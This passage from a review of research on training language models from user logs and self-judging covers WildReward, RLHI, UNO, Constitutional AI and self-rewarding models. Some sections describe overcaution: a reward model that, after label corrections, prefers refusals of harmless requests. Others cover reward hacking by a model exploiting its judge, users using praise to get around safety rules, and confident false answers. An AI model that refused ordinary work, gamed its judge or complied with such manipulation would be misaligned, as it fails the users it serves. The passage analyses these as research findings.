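These figures depend heavily on the labelling method. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of the failure labels when both read a short report of signals that models had found in each conversation, but on 86% when they read the conversations themselves. Two models that work from the same report can repeat its mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the labels are correct. The 79% share of failures that were invisible also includes conversations with a single user message, where the user had no chance to complain about the response. In multi-turn conversations, the share was 50%.

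Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. Failures became much less common. The vast majority were still invisible, which was almost inevitable because no user was there to react to the new answers.

In some silent failures, the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. In one type, which Potts and Sudhof call "the confidence trap", the model gives a false answer with complete confidence, often citing sources that sound real, and the user accepts it. A smaller, older dataset also suggests that errors often pass without comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot contained 48 annotated errors but only 11 instances of feedback.

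### Follow-ups that are not complaints

People also change their minds, add details or ask for something extra. A user who gets a good pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has corrected the model only in a loose sense, since the original request didn't mention vegan food. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives this example and reports that Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, judged that only 47.9% of the pieces of negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human annotator who reviewed 165 of these verdicts agreed with 86% of them.

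The rest could still help a model adapt to one person. But a developer who marks the vegan recipe as better than the original teaches the model to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them.

The judge also needs to see the reply to tell whether a complaint is fair. In another of Jin and colleagues' examples, a user asked for a 2,000-word essay and then objected, "i said 2000 + word". The essay was about 9,500 characters, or roughly 1,500 words, so the user was right. GPT-4o couldn't check this because it saw only the two user messages.

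### Anger at refusals and praise for compliance

A user may be angry because the model did the right thing. Peng and colleagues found about 572 cases in which users reacted badly to a justified refusal, and corrected the labels. These cases were only 0.3% of their data, but the reward model's accuracy on a test of such refusals was 90% with the corrections and 29% without them. But refusals are too rare to explain most negative feedback. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 1% of WildChat responses, and refusals were about as common before negative feedback as elsewhere.

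Praise can also make a bad response look good. Liu and colleagues found that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones in both WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. When they read the conversations, they found users praising the model for going along with inappropriate requests. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it. A selection rule that keeps every praised response would keep these too. Still, the requests that led to praise in WildChat also scored slightly higher on quality than random ones, so some users were probably praising good answers to demanding questions.

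### Is the feedback too noisy to learn from?

Liu and colleagues call user feedback "noisy as a learning signal", partly because of mixed training results and partly because of a rewriting test. In the test, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request whose first answer had drawn negative feedback, one using the feedback and one using only the original request. On WildChat, a reward model preferred the answer that used the feedback in 44% of comparisons when its input included the user's feedback, but in only 9% when it did not.

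In their 2026 paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the judges are at fault. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for instance by removing the condition from a database command so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. Two models tried to improve the answers. With feedback that explained the fix, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 96% of the errors, compared with 86% without feedback. The same kind of feedback raised the rate for Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 43% to 78%. In a smaller test, feedback that indicated only that something was wrong raised Qwen's rate from 49% to 60%.

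A stronger Gemini model then chose between the two revisions in cases where only the one made with feedback had fixed the error. It chose the correct one 81% of the time for Qwen's revisions but only 55% for Gemini 3 Flash's. Errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not find without feedback were often hard for the stronger model to notice too.

The judge did worse on real conversations, choosing the revision that addressed the feedback 54% of the time for Qwen and 34% for Gemini 3 Flash. This result is less certain because another model decided which revisions had addressed the feedback. That model agreed well with humans on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24).

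The planted errors are still good evidence that a judge can reject a real correction. A pipeline like Jin and colleagues', in which a judge approves every rewrite, could therefore discard the corrections the model most needs, since those are the ones it could not have made without the user.

### Frequency, variety and benefit

Logs are better evidence of what people ask for, how often they ask and how much they differ than of whether they are satisfied. Jin and colleagues analyzed the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users and found that 50% preferred expansive responses and 36% concise ones, while 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% answers that a beginner could follow. Training on the more common preference would serve a large minority badly. The exact shares may not hold outside WildChat's technical user base, and a model inferred the preferences from what users wrote.

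Whether an answer was good for the user often depends on what happened after the conversation, such as whether a landlord accepted a tenant's notice. The log ends before that, but a developer could ask the user later how things turned out.

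## Training experiments on conversations selected by a model

Training a newer model on logged responses as they are can make it worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on ChatGPT's replies in a set of WildChat conversations. Its score fell from 37.9% to 18.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a model judge compares responses with GPT-4's and scores are adjusted for length. It also fell from 81.9% to 73.2% on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses follow instructions such as word limits. Some of the replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which does worse than Qwen3-4B on many benchmarks, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

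The experiments that did improve a model used the logs differently. Some replaced the replies that users disliked, some trained a judge on users' reactions, and one trained on the users' own messages.

### Rewriting replies that drew complaints

In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned users' complaints into preference pairs. GPT-4o searched 148,715 multi-turn WildChat conversations using nine criteria for satisfaction, such as gratitude, and nine for dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. The model agreed fairly well with human annotators on satisfaction (a kappa of 0.69) but less well on dissatisfaction (0.50). Dissatisfaction matters more here because the complaints identify the responses to reject.

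GPT-4o then summarized what each user seemed to want, for example concise and direct answers, and wrote a new response with that summary in its instructions. The new response became the preferred one and the reply that had drawn the complaint the rejected one, giving 20,281 pairs. In another version, a smaller model wrote both responses, one with the summary and one without.

The team checked 500 pairs by asking GPT-4o which response was better. Without the summary, GPT-4o often favored the response that ignored the user's preferences. With the summary as a checklist, it chose the intended response more than 70% of the time when GPT-4o had written that response, but only about half the time when a smaller model had. Shi and colleagues discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this test but kept all of GPT-4o's. They report that models fine-tuned on the pairs matched user preferences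 better, both on standard benchmarks and on held-out conversations. But GPT-4o graded the held-out conversations using the same kind of summary that had guided the preferred responses, which gives an advantage to models that learned to imitate those responses.

Jin and colleagues call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI). In one of its two methods, user-guided rewrites, the policy itself (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters) uses the user's follow-up to revise the reply. The revision should not be much longer than the original unless the user asked for more. A model also reads the user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that person likes to be answered. The researchers add this list, which they call a persona, to the request during DPO training so that the policy learns to connect a description of a user with the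 responses that suit them.

Two filters decide which pairs to keep. One drops a rewrite if Athene-RM-8B, a reward model given the persona, scores it below the original. The other is meant to remove poor requests by requiring that the rejected response exceed a minimum length and a minimum score, and that the two scores differ by at most 1. The reasoning is that vague requests tend to produce short responses and widely scattered scores. The length minimum also excludes a rejected response as short as "thirty days", however wrong it is.

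These filters produced most of the gain. Training on the filtered rewrites gained 23.4 points on an evaluation based on WildChat users and 17.7 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without the filters. (The paper's main tables imply filtered gains of about 22 points on each, which are still far larger than the unfiltered gains.) Jin and colleagues conclude that real interaction data are too noisy to use unfiltered. But they report only the filters' combined effect, so the improvement could have come from rejecting bad rewrites, from choosing longer and more demanding tasks, or from both.

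### How much the user's words contributed

The evaluation based on WildChat users covered 100 people, whose last five conversations were held out from training. OpenAI's o3 model judged whether each user would prefer the new response or ChatGPT's original one. The untrained Llama model won 32.5% of these comparisons, and the model trained on user-guided rewrites won 52.0%, or 54.9% when its prompt included the persona.

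As a control, the team followed the same procedure but had Llama write a new response without seeing the earlier reply or the user's feedback. The model trained on these responses had a win rate of 46.3%, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on what users had said about the first reply. The feedback added almost nothing on the standard benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model trained with it scored 35.2% and the control scored 34.7%. The feedback helped most with personalization. When both models had the persona in their prompts, o3 judged that the model trained on user-guided rewrites suited the user better than ChatGPT in 62.5% of cases, compared with 54.6% for the control.

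Ten people also judged 50 randomly chosen turns each, without knowing which model had written which response. They preferred the model trained on user-guided rewrites to the original Llama 72.6% of the time, and the model trained with RLHI's other method 74.0% of the time. This shows that the gains were not just a product of o3's judgments. However, the participants were judging on behalf of strangers, and the reported comparisons are only with the original Llama. The results support RLHI as a whole but not the specific claim that user feedback made it work.

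The researchers simulated users correcting a model's mathematics because they could not find public logs of such conversations. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions in which human experts had marked the faulty steps, and wrote user messages such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Training Llama on its own revisions raised its average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. These benchmarks have known answers, so the scores do not depend on a judge's preferences. However, the simulated users always pointed to a step that an expert had marked as wrong, while real users often miss errors or complain about correct steps.

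### Learning from follow-ups without a judge

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* also tests a method that needs no reward model and no preference pairs. It calculates how probable each token of the logged reply is under the policy, first with only the earlier conversation as context and then with the user's follow-up added. The training signal for a token is the difference between the two log probabilities:

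A = log π(token | conversation, follow-up) − log π(token | conversation)

Training makes tokens with a positive A more probable and tokens with a negative A less probable. Suppose a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The words after "YES" are less probable given the complaint, so training discourages them but not the "YES". If the user had changed the subject instead, the probabilities with and without the user's message would be nearly the same, and training would change the policy very little. Many irrelevant messages therefore have almost no effect, even without a separate filter.

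The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 of the WildFeedback conversations, which GPT-4o had selected because they contained feedback, and separately on a random WildChat sample of the same size. They stress that the random sample did little harm and still produced some gains. But the selected conversations raised the average of the five reported benchmark scores by 1.7 points, compared with 0.3 for the random ones.

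These gains are much smaller than RLHI's, but Qwen3-8B started from a far higher score on AlpacaEval 2.0 (49.3%, compared with 20.9% for Llama). The method also has no protection against users who encourage bad behavior. A follow-up that praises a harmful answer can reinforce it, and the paper acknowledges that the training signal cannot distinguish benign users from hostile ones.

### Scoring new responses for a particular user

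Most requests have no follow-up that explains what was wrong with the response. RLHI's other method, user-based rewards, needs only the request and the persona. Athene-RM-8B picks the best and worst of 64 responses given the persona to form a preference pair. Training uses online DPO, in which the policy generates new candidates as it trains, so the pairs stay on-policy.

The resulting model won 51.3% of the comparisons judged by o3, and a control whose reward model was not given the persona won 47.9%. The persona made more difference to personalization, with scores of 61.0% and 52.7%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no information about individual users, the two models scored 77.9% and 77.0%. Nearly all of the 57-point gain over the original Llama therefore came from generic reward-model training.

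The gap between the two RLHI methods also depends on the evaluation. User-based rewards scored more than twice as high as user-guided rewrites on AlpacaEval 2.0 (77.9% against 35.2%), but the two were about equal on real WildChat conversations. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would therefore probably abandon the rewrites. Jin and colleagues suggest that the benchmark gap arises because the rewrites come from long conversations, while AlpacaEval uses single, difficult requests.

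### Estimating how a user would react

A judge can also learn, or guess, how people react to a response, and then apply this to responses that no user has seen. In an early version of this idea, *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2025) wrote 30 positive follow-ups, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and 30 negative ones, such as "You didn't adhere to my instructions." They scored each response by the average log probability a language model assigned to the positive follow-ups minus the average for the negative ones, because a good response should make thanks more likely and complaints less likely.

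With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the judge and no further training, this score picked the preferred response 66.4% of the time on average across eight datasets. Accuracy fell to 57.5% without the positive follow-ups and to 54.7% without the negative ones. ArmoRM, a conventional reward model trained on about a million annotated pairs, averaged 76.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then had each policy write several responses to each of 100,000 requests and used the best- and worst-scoring ones for DPO. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 28.7% to 33.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, but Qwen2-7B-Instruct fell from 29.7% to 28.8%. Qwen improved, to 34.3%, only after the researchers fine-tuned the judge on written critiques from an existing dataset, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rephrased to sound like user feedback. No real user's reaction entered the score, so the experiment shows that a model's estimate of user satisfaction can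 be useful for judging responses, but it provides little evidence about learning from logs.

### Training a reward model on real reactions

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward on what WildChat users really wrote, which gpt-oss-120b had sorted into five levels:

- explicit rejection
- correction of an error
- neutral or ambiguous
- positive engagement
- explicit satisfaction

The team then discarded the neutral level and numbered the others from 1 to 4, which left 186,000 examples.

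The levels have an order, but the distances between them are unknown. An explicit rejection is worse than a correction, but nobody can say whether it is twice as bad. WildReward therefore uses ordinal regression, in which the model answers three yes-or-no questions about each response: is the level above 1, above 2, and above 3? If y is the true level and P(y > k) the predicted probability that it is above k, the loss is

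L = −Σ log(probability the model gave to the correct answer to "is y > k?"), for k = 1, 2, 3

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 that the user's reaction is above levels 1, 2 and 3. If the reaction was level 3, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, and the loss is 0.72. The loss would be 1.13 for level 2 and 3.32 for level 1, so the penalty grows as the actual level gets further from the prediction. The response's final score is 1 plus the three probabilities, or 2.6.

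Because the labels describe single responses, WildReward's scores should be more comparable across requests than those of a model trained on pairs. A developer needs this comparability to apply one threshold to a whole log. Peng and colleagues tested it on 948 held-out WildChat examples, checked by hand, by measuring how often a response that pleased its user scored above one that displeased a different user. WildReward did significantly better than conventional reward models, but it had an advantage because its training and test labels came from the same source and nearly the same procedure.

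Results on standard reward-model tests were mixed. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 69.7% on the part of RM-Bench where style and length tend to favor the wrong answer, compared with 62.8% for the best rival. On RewardBench, a more general test, it scored 86.0%, compared with 95.1% for the best rival. Peng and colleagues suggest that users often complain about long but incorrect answers, which would teach the model not to score answers higher for being long.

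Variety among users helped both WildReward and RLHI. WildReward did better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many people. Jin and colleagues similarly found that RLHI did better when trained on 1,268 users than on 10 users who had many conversations each. A selection rule that mostly kept the heaviest users' conversations could lose this benefit even if the training set stayed the same size.

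Dropping the neutral reactions can also bias the training data, because people who react may differ from people who stay silent. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes this problem for actions such as copying or liking a response. Users copy a response only if they both value it and are inclined to act on it. If people copied 30% of good code answers but only 3% of good conversational ones, a model trained on copies would learn to rate code answers above conversational ones.

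### What 572 corrected labels changed

Peng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version of WildReward with and without correcting the labels of roughly 572 complaints about justified refusals, and found that the corrections had both a benefit and a drawback.

| RM-Bench safety test | Without corrections | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers a refusal when the request is sensitive | 28.5% | 90.4% |
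| Prefers a helpful answer when the request is harmless | 97.0% | 72.0% |

The corrections made the judge too favorable to refusals, and it ranked 28% of the harmless cases wrongly, up from 3%. The average of the two scores still rose from 63% to 81%. But a policy trained with this judge might learn to refuse ordinary requests, and the team's later training test did not measure refusals. Rare cases like these can determine how a judge behaves in a whole area, and a random check of a few hundred labels would probably include only one or two of them.

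### Using WildReward to train a policy

To test whether WildReward could improve a policy, the researchers used it to select responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 20,000 requests came from the instruction dataset Infinity-Instruct, not from user logs. In the offline version, Llama generated four responses to each request before training began. In the online version, it generated eight per request during training. Both versions used DPO to train Llama on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

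| | Original Llama | Offline, WildReward | Online, ArmoRM | Online, WildReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.6 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 87.9 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 49.6 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 51.6 |
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 48.0 | 48.5 | 50.3 | 48.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 78.7 | 80.9 | 80.6 | 82.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (model-judged) | 33.1 | 33.8 | 37.9 | 41.3 |
| Arena-Hard (model-judged) | 55.7 | 55.4 | 57.7 | 63.5 |
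| **Average** | **58.1** | **58.6** | **60.4** | **62.6** |

The largest gains were on the two benchmarks that GPT-4o mini graded, but accuracy also rose on the four that need no judge of quality. The policy therefore probably learned more than how to score well with model judges. Offline training with the same WildReward scores brought almost no benefit. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between a fixed set of responses and a changing policy, although the online version also had twice as many candidates to choose from. If they are right, a log may be more useful for training a judge than for training the policy directly on its responses.

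### Testing the trained model before using it

*Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes UNO, a system in which a judge also checks what the policy has learned. The base model turns each user's feedback into short rules, such as "explain technical terms", and discards conversations that yield none. It then revises its original response to follow the rules, and the two versions form a preference pair.

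UNO groups similar conversations and estimates how surprising their feedback is. The base model predicts rules from the request alone, and a small model measures how far these are from the rules produced from the user's feedback. If the two sets of rules are close, the feedback is probably a refinement that the model can safely learn. If they are far apart, the feedback could be a valuable lesson or noise, and the model cannot reliably tell which.

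For each group with unsurprising feedback, UNO trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the base model unchanged. The base model then judges the adapter's responses against its own, using the users' rules as the standard. UNO keeps the adapter only if its responses win more than 53% of the time. For all other groups, UNO trains a critic that predicts what users would complain about, and the base model revises its draft to address those complaints.

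Without these safeguards, training on the same pairs often lowered scores. On tasks with short requests and long answers, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 74.4 to 70.4 with ordinary DPO but rose to 77.1 with UNO. On tasks with long inputs and short answers, the score of Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter phi-4 fell from 46.5 to 32.6 with DPO but rose to 52.6 with UNO.

The judge's check of the finished adapters accounted for much of the difference. When the researchers used the last version from training instead, Qwen's score on the first of these tasks was 69.2, below the untrained model's. The earlier estimate of how surprising the feedback was did not affect the final quality, since the later check caught the same failures. But the estimate cut the amount of DPO training by more than half on three of the four kinds of task. The evidence is thin because the experiments used only twelve groups of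 conversations across the four kinds of task.

Most of the users were also simulated. The benchmark paper reports that people could not tell its simulated logs from real ones, but a simulator may give clearer and more consistent feedback than real users do. Wang and colleagues also trained UNO on 1,200 real WildChat examples, and it beat the other methods on held-out examples. That result depends on the scores of WildReward, which was itself trained on user reactions in WildChat.

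### Learning from the code that users keep

Code completion offers a record of what the user finally decided to write, which chat logs usually lack. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent made training data from the edits of its developers, who use a tool that suggests code at the cursor. The system records the code before and after the cursor and tracks the gap between them. When the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system takes whatever is in the gap as the correct completion, whether or not it resembles the model's suggestion.

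Developers often write far more than a single suggestion should contain, so a language model cut the code down to the piece they needed at that moment. Another model checked for invalid syntax, passwords and malicious code. It also removed examples in which the context and the recorded edit conflicted on whether any suggestion was needed. The team also reduced the share of very short completions, very long ones and unusual edits such as large pastes, then fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model on 50,000 examples.

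Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among users outside the company, the acceptance rate was 25.0% for the earlier model and 37.6% for the Echo model. Users decided which suggestions to accept, so the result does not depend on a model's judgment of quality.

Acceptance can rise for reasons other than better code. The team trained the model to stay silent when no suggestion was needed, and a model that offers only its safest suggestions will have a larger share of them accepted. Greater caution cannot be the whole explanation, because the share of all code that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, though this increase was much smaller than the one in acceptance. The five-month figures also combine changes to extraction, rewriting, checking and the mix of examples, and Dong and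 colleagues do not report results without the model-based checks. Echo therefore shows that the whole process worked, but it does not establish whether selection by a model was responsible.

The Echo team acknowledges that code a developer keeps can also be a quick fix that causes trouble later. A model trained on that code will learn the same shortcut.

### Who graded the results

| Work | Largest policy (parameters) | Source of the user reactions | Main measure of success |
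|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 8 billion | WildChat | Model judges |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 billion | Invented follow-ups | Model judges |
| Jin and colleagues | 8 billion | WildChat, with the assistant's replies regenerated | Model judges, ten people, reasoning tests |
| Peng and colleagues | 8 billion | WildChat | Model judges, tests with checkable answers |
| Wang and colleagues (UNO) | 14 billion | Mostly simulated | Benchmark scores, WildReward |
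| Dong and colleagues (Echo) | 6.7 billion | Tencent's developers | Acceptance by users |

Model judges can be poor at predicting what a particular person will prefer. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), two recent general models, given no examples, agreed with people's choices between two responses only 53% and 55% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Reward models that also used signals such as mouse movements did much better. Judges may do better when the responses differ more in quality, but the result is a reason for caution about evaluations like Jin and colleagues', in which o3 predicts what an absent user would have liked. Judges also tend to favor some kinds of writing, including their own, so a policy trained on data selected by one model can score well with another that has similar biases.

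All of these policies are small by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model might understand users' complaints better, but it would also make fewer of the mistakes that users complain about. The experiments can't show which effect would be larger.

Few of these experiments test what happens after the improved model is returned to its users. Online DPO generates new responses during training, but in RLHI and WildReward the judge stayed fixed and no new users reacted to the results. UNO ran a second round in a test with phi-4. After training on half of the requests, the updated model answered the other half, simulated users reacted, and the system trained again. Scores improved on most tasks, but two rounds are too few to show whether errors build up. Echo's process ran for months with real developers, and the model's suggestions may have influenced the code they wrote later.

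## Training experiments in which a model judges its own outputs

The judge can also be the model being trained, an earlier version of it, or a closely related model. The developer then needs no stronger model and few human labels, and the judge may improve as the trained model does. But the same gap in knowledge that causes a model to give a wrong answer may also cause it to approve that answer. Most self-judging experiments use responses sampled for training rather than conversations with users, so there is no user reaction to correct the judge's score.

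### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's attempt to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answers as harmful. The researchers started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it tended to comply with dangerous requests. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. People wrote about a quarter of these prompts, and a language model wrote the rest.

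In the first stage, the model answers a prompt, criticizes its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, the "constitution", and then revises the answer. When a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, for example, the first answer recommends an app, the critique points out that this invades the neighbor's privacy, and the revision advises against it. The team repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers.

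The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers, so the model didn't need to diagnose a fault correctly to improve an answer. For large models, asking for a revision without a critique worked almost as well.

The second stage replaces human preference labels about harm with labels from a model. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a pretrained language model answers a multiple-choice question about which one better fits a principle. The label is the probability that the judge gives to each option, so the labels preserve how close each comparison was. Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

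Training on the judge's probabilities worked much better than training on all-or-nothing verdicts. But when the judge reasoned in writing first, it became almost certain of every choice, and policies trained on its labels gave more extreme responses. The team got the best results by restricting the judge's probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which kept its choice but removed nearly all of its confidence.

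Crowdworkers who compared the models in conversation judged the resulting policy less harmful than an equally helpful one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. It was also almost never evasive. However, the comparison was biased toward the new method, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal, while the human labels behind the older policy were collected when the instructions probably rewarded evasion. Part of the advantage may be that a developer can rewrite a principle in minutes, while changing human labels means collecting them again.

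With too much training, the trained model became harsh towards users or added stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### AI labels compared with human labels

To isolate the effect of the labels, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023, *RLAIF vs. RLHF*) had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, label pairs of responses that people had already compared. They showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because models tend to favor a response based on its position. They then trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and used each to train a policy from PaLM 2 Extra Small. People ranked the policies' responses.

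| Share of comparisons won | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF against the starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 52% |
| RLAIF with a judge the size of the policy, against the starting policy | 68% | not tested |
| Small judge scoring responses directly, against the starting policy | 74% | 66% |

RLAIF and RLHF were statistically indistinguishable on both tasks. On a third task, avoiding harm, people rated 88% of RLAIF's responses harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for the starting policy. Both methods made responses longer, but their gains over the starting policy remained after correcting for length.

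PaLM 2 Large is much bigger than the policy, so the first row partly shows a small model learning from a larger one. The last row is better evidence of self-improvement. In that experiment, the small judge rated each new response from 1 to 10 during training, without a separate reward model. In the dialogue task, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still won 66% of comparisons with that model.

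The small judge agreed with people's choices on summaries only 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large. People agree with each other on these summaries about 73% to 77% of the time. Yet the policy trained on the small judge's labels won 68% of its comparisons, not significantly fewer than the 71% won by the policy trained on the large judge's labels. A reward model trained on thousands of labels can average out random mistakes, which may explain this result, but it cannot average out mistakes that the judge makes consistently. Lee and colleagues warn that training on AI labels could amplify the labeling model's biases.

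### Self-rewarding models

In these experiments the judge stayed fixed while the policy changed. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the two improve together by using one model for both jobs. Their procedure, which they tested on Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer.
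2. Have a separate, fixed model write new requests in the style of the human ones.
3. Have the current model write four responses to each request.
4. Have the same model score each response three times, from 0 to 5, and average the scores.
5. Pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the pair if they tie.
6. Train the model on the pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with the new model.

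The scoring prompt has the model add one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A model fine-tuned only on the human answers agreed with human rankings of pairs 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with one that described the five points as levels of quality.

The team ran the loop twice. Round 1 in the table is the model after step 1, before any training on its own judgments.

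| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Judge's agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average length of answers (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

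Answers more than doubled in length, and these AlpacaEval win rates are not corrected for length, so some of the apparent gain may come from GPT-4's preference for longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred those from later rounds. But people can also favor longer text, as OpenAI found with summaries.

The judge improved by three points without any new examples of judging, perhaps because it got better at following instructions in general. The judging examples in step 1 produced a much larger gain, from 65.1% to 78.7%. Those examples included only verdicts that matched human rankings, so most of the improvement in judging depended on human labels.

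MT-Bench scores improved least in mathematics and reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge. They also found that fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses alone did not help, while training on pairs of responses did.

### Training the judge as well

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) starts from the concern that a model will soon stop improving, or learn to exploit its judge, if training does not also improve the judge. It gives the model a third role as a "meta-judge", which compares two of the model's own judgments and picks the more accurate one.

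The model writes seven responses to each request and judges each response 11 times. The researchers then take the response whose scores vary most, since the judge is least certain about it. A meta-judge compares the judgments of that response two at a time, and the best and worst judgments become a preference pair for DPO, used to improve the model's judging. Training also uses a separate set of pairs to improve the model's answers.

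The method also counteracts the judge's bias toward longer responses. Suppose the scores for one request range from 2.8 to 4.8 and the developer sets the tolerance at 0.4 of that range. The method then treats all responses scoring at least 4.0 as equally good and selects the shortest as the preferred response. It selects the longest response scoring 3.6 or less as the rejected one. In the lease conversation, the method could therefore prefer "Sixty days" to a correct three-paragraph answer that scored slightly higher.

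Four rounds of training raised the length-adjusted win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 22.9% to 39.4%. Self-rewarding with the same length rule raised it to 35.5%. On Arena-Hard, which has more difficult requests, the model's score rose from 20.6% to 29.1%, compared with 27.3% for self-rewarding. GPT-4 models graded both tests.

It is less clear that better judging caused the difference. On pairs of responses where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the final meta-rewarded model agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original Llama and 53.0% for the final self-rewarded model. When each model instead chose its own best and worst responses and GPT-4 checked the choice, both methods ended at about 64% agreement. Agreement with human rankings improved at first but did not stay higher.

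The meta-judge soon became biased toward higher scores. When two judgments gave different scores, it chose the higher one 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. The researchers trained the model's judging only in the first two rounds and used the last two to improve its answers.

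In the first round, the win rate was 24.6% when Starling-RM-34B, a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters, chose the pairs, compared with 27.9% when the 8-billion-parameter model judged itself. The researchers suspect that Starling favored long answers.

### Filtering by a known answer

In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own training data without having to judge it. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, write out its reasoning before answering questions with known answers. They kept the reasoning only if the final answer was correct, fine-tuned the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

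Questions that the model always gets wrong would never enter the training set, so the researchers gave it the correct answers to these as hints, had it write reasoning that led to them, and removed the hints before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy reached 68.8% without the hints and 72.5% with them, compared with 60.0% from fine-tuning on the answers alone. On school mathematics, accuracy rose only from 5.8% to 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

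An answer key checks only the final answer. If a model reasons soundly on 50 of 100 five-option questions and guesses on the rest, about 60 answers will pass, a sixth of them guesses. With yes-or-no questions, about 75 will pass, a third of them guesses. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts to solve more problems, more wrong reasoning led to the right answer, and the models trained on it did worse. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that this kind of filtering often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

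*Beyond Human Data* applied a similar filter to Google's much larger PaLM 2 models, in a method called ReST-EM. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, or 64 programs for each task in APPS, a coding benchmark. The researchers checked solutions against an answer key and programs against test cases, discarded the failures, and kept at most ten successes per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. In each round, they trained the original model again instead of continuing from the previous round's model.

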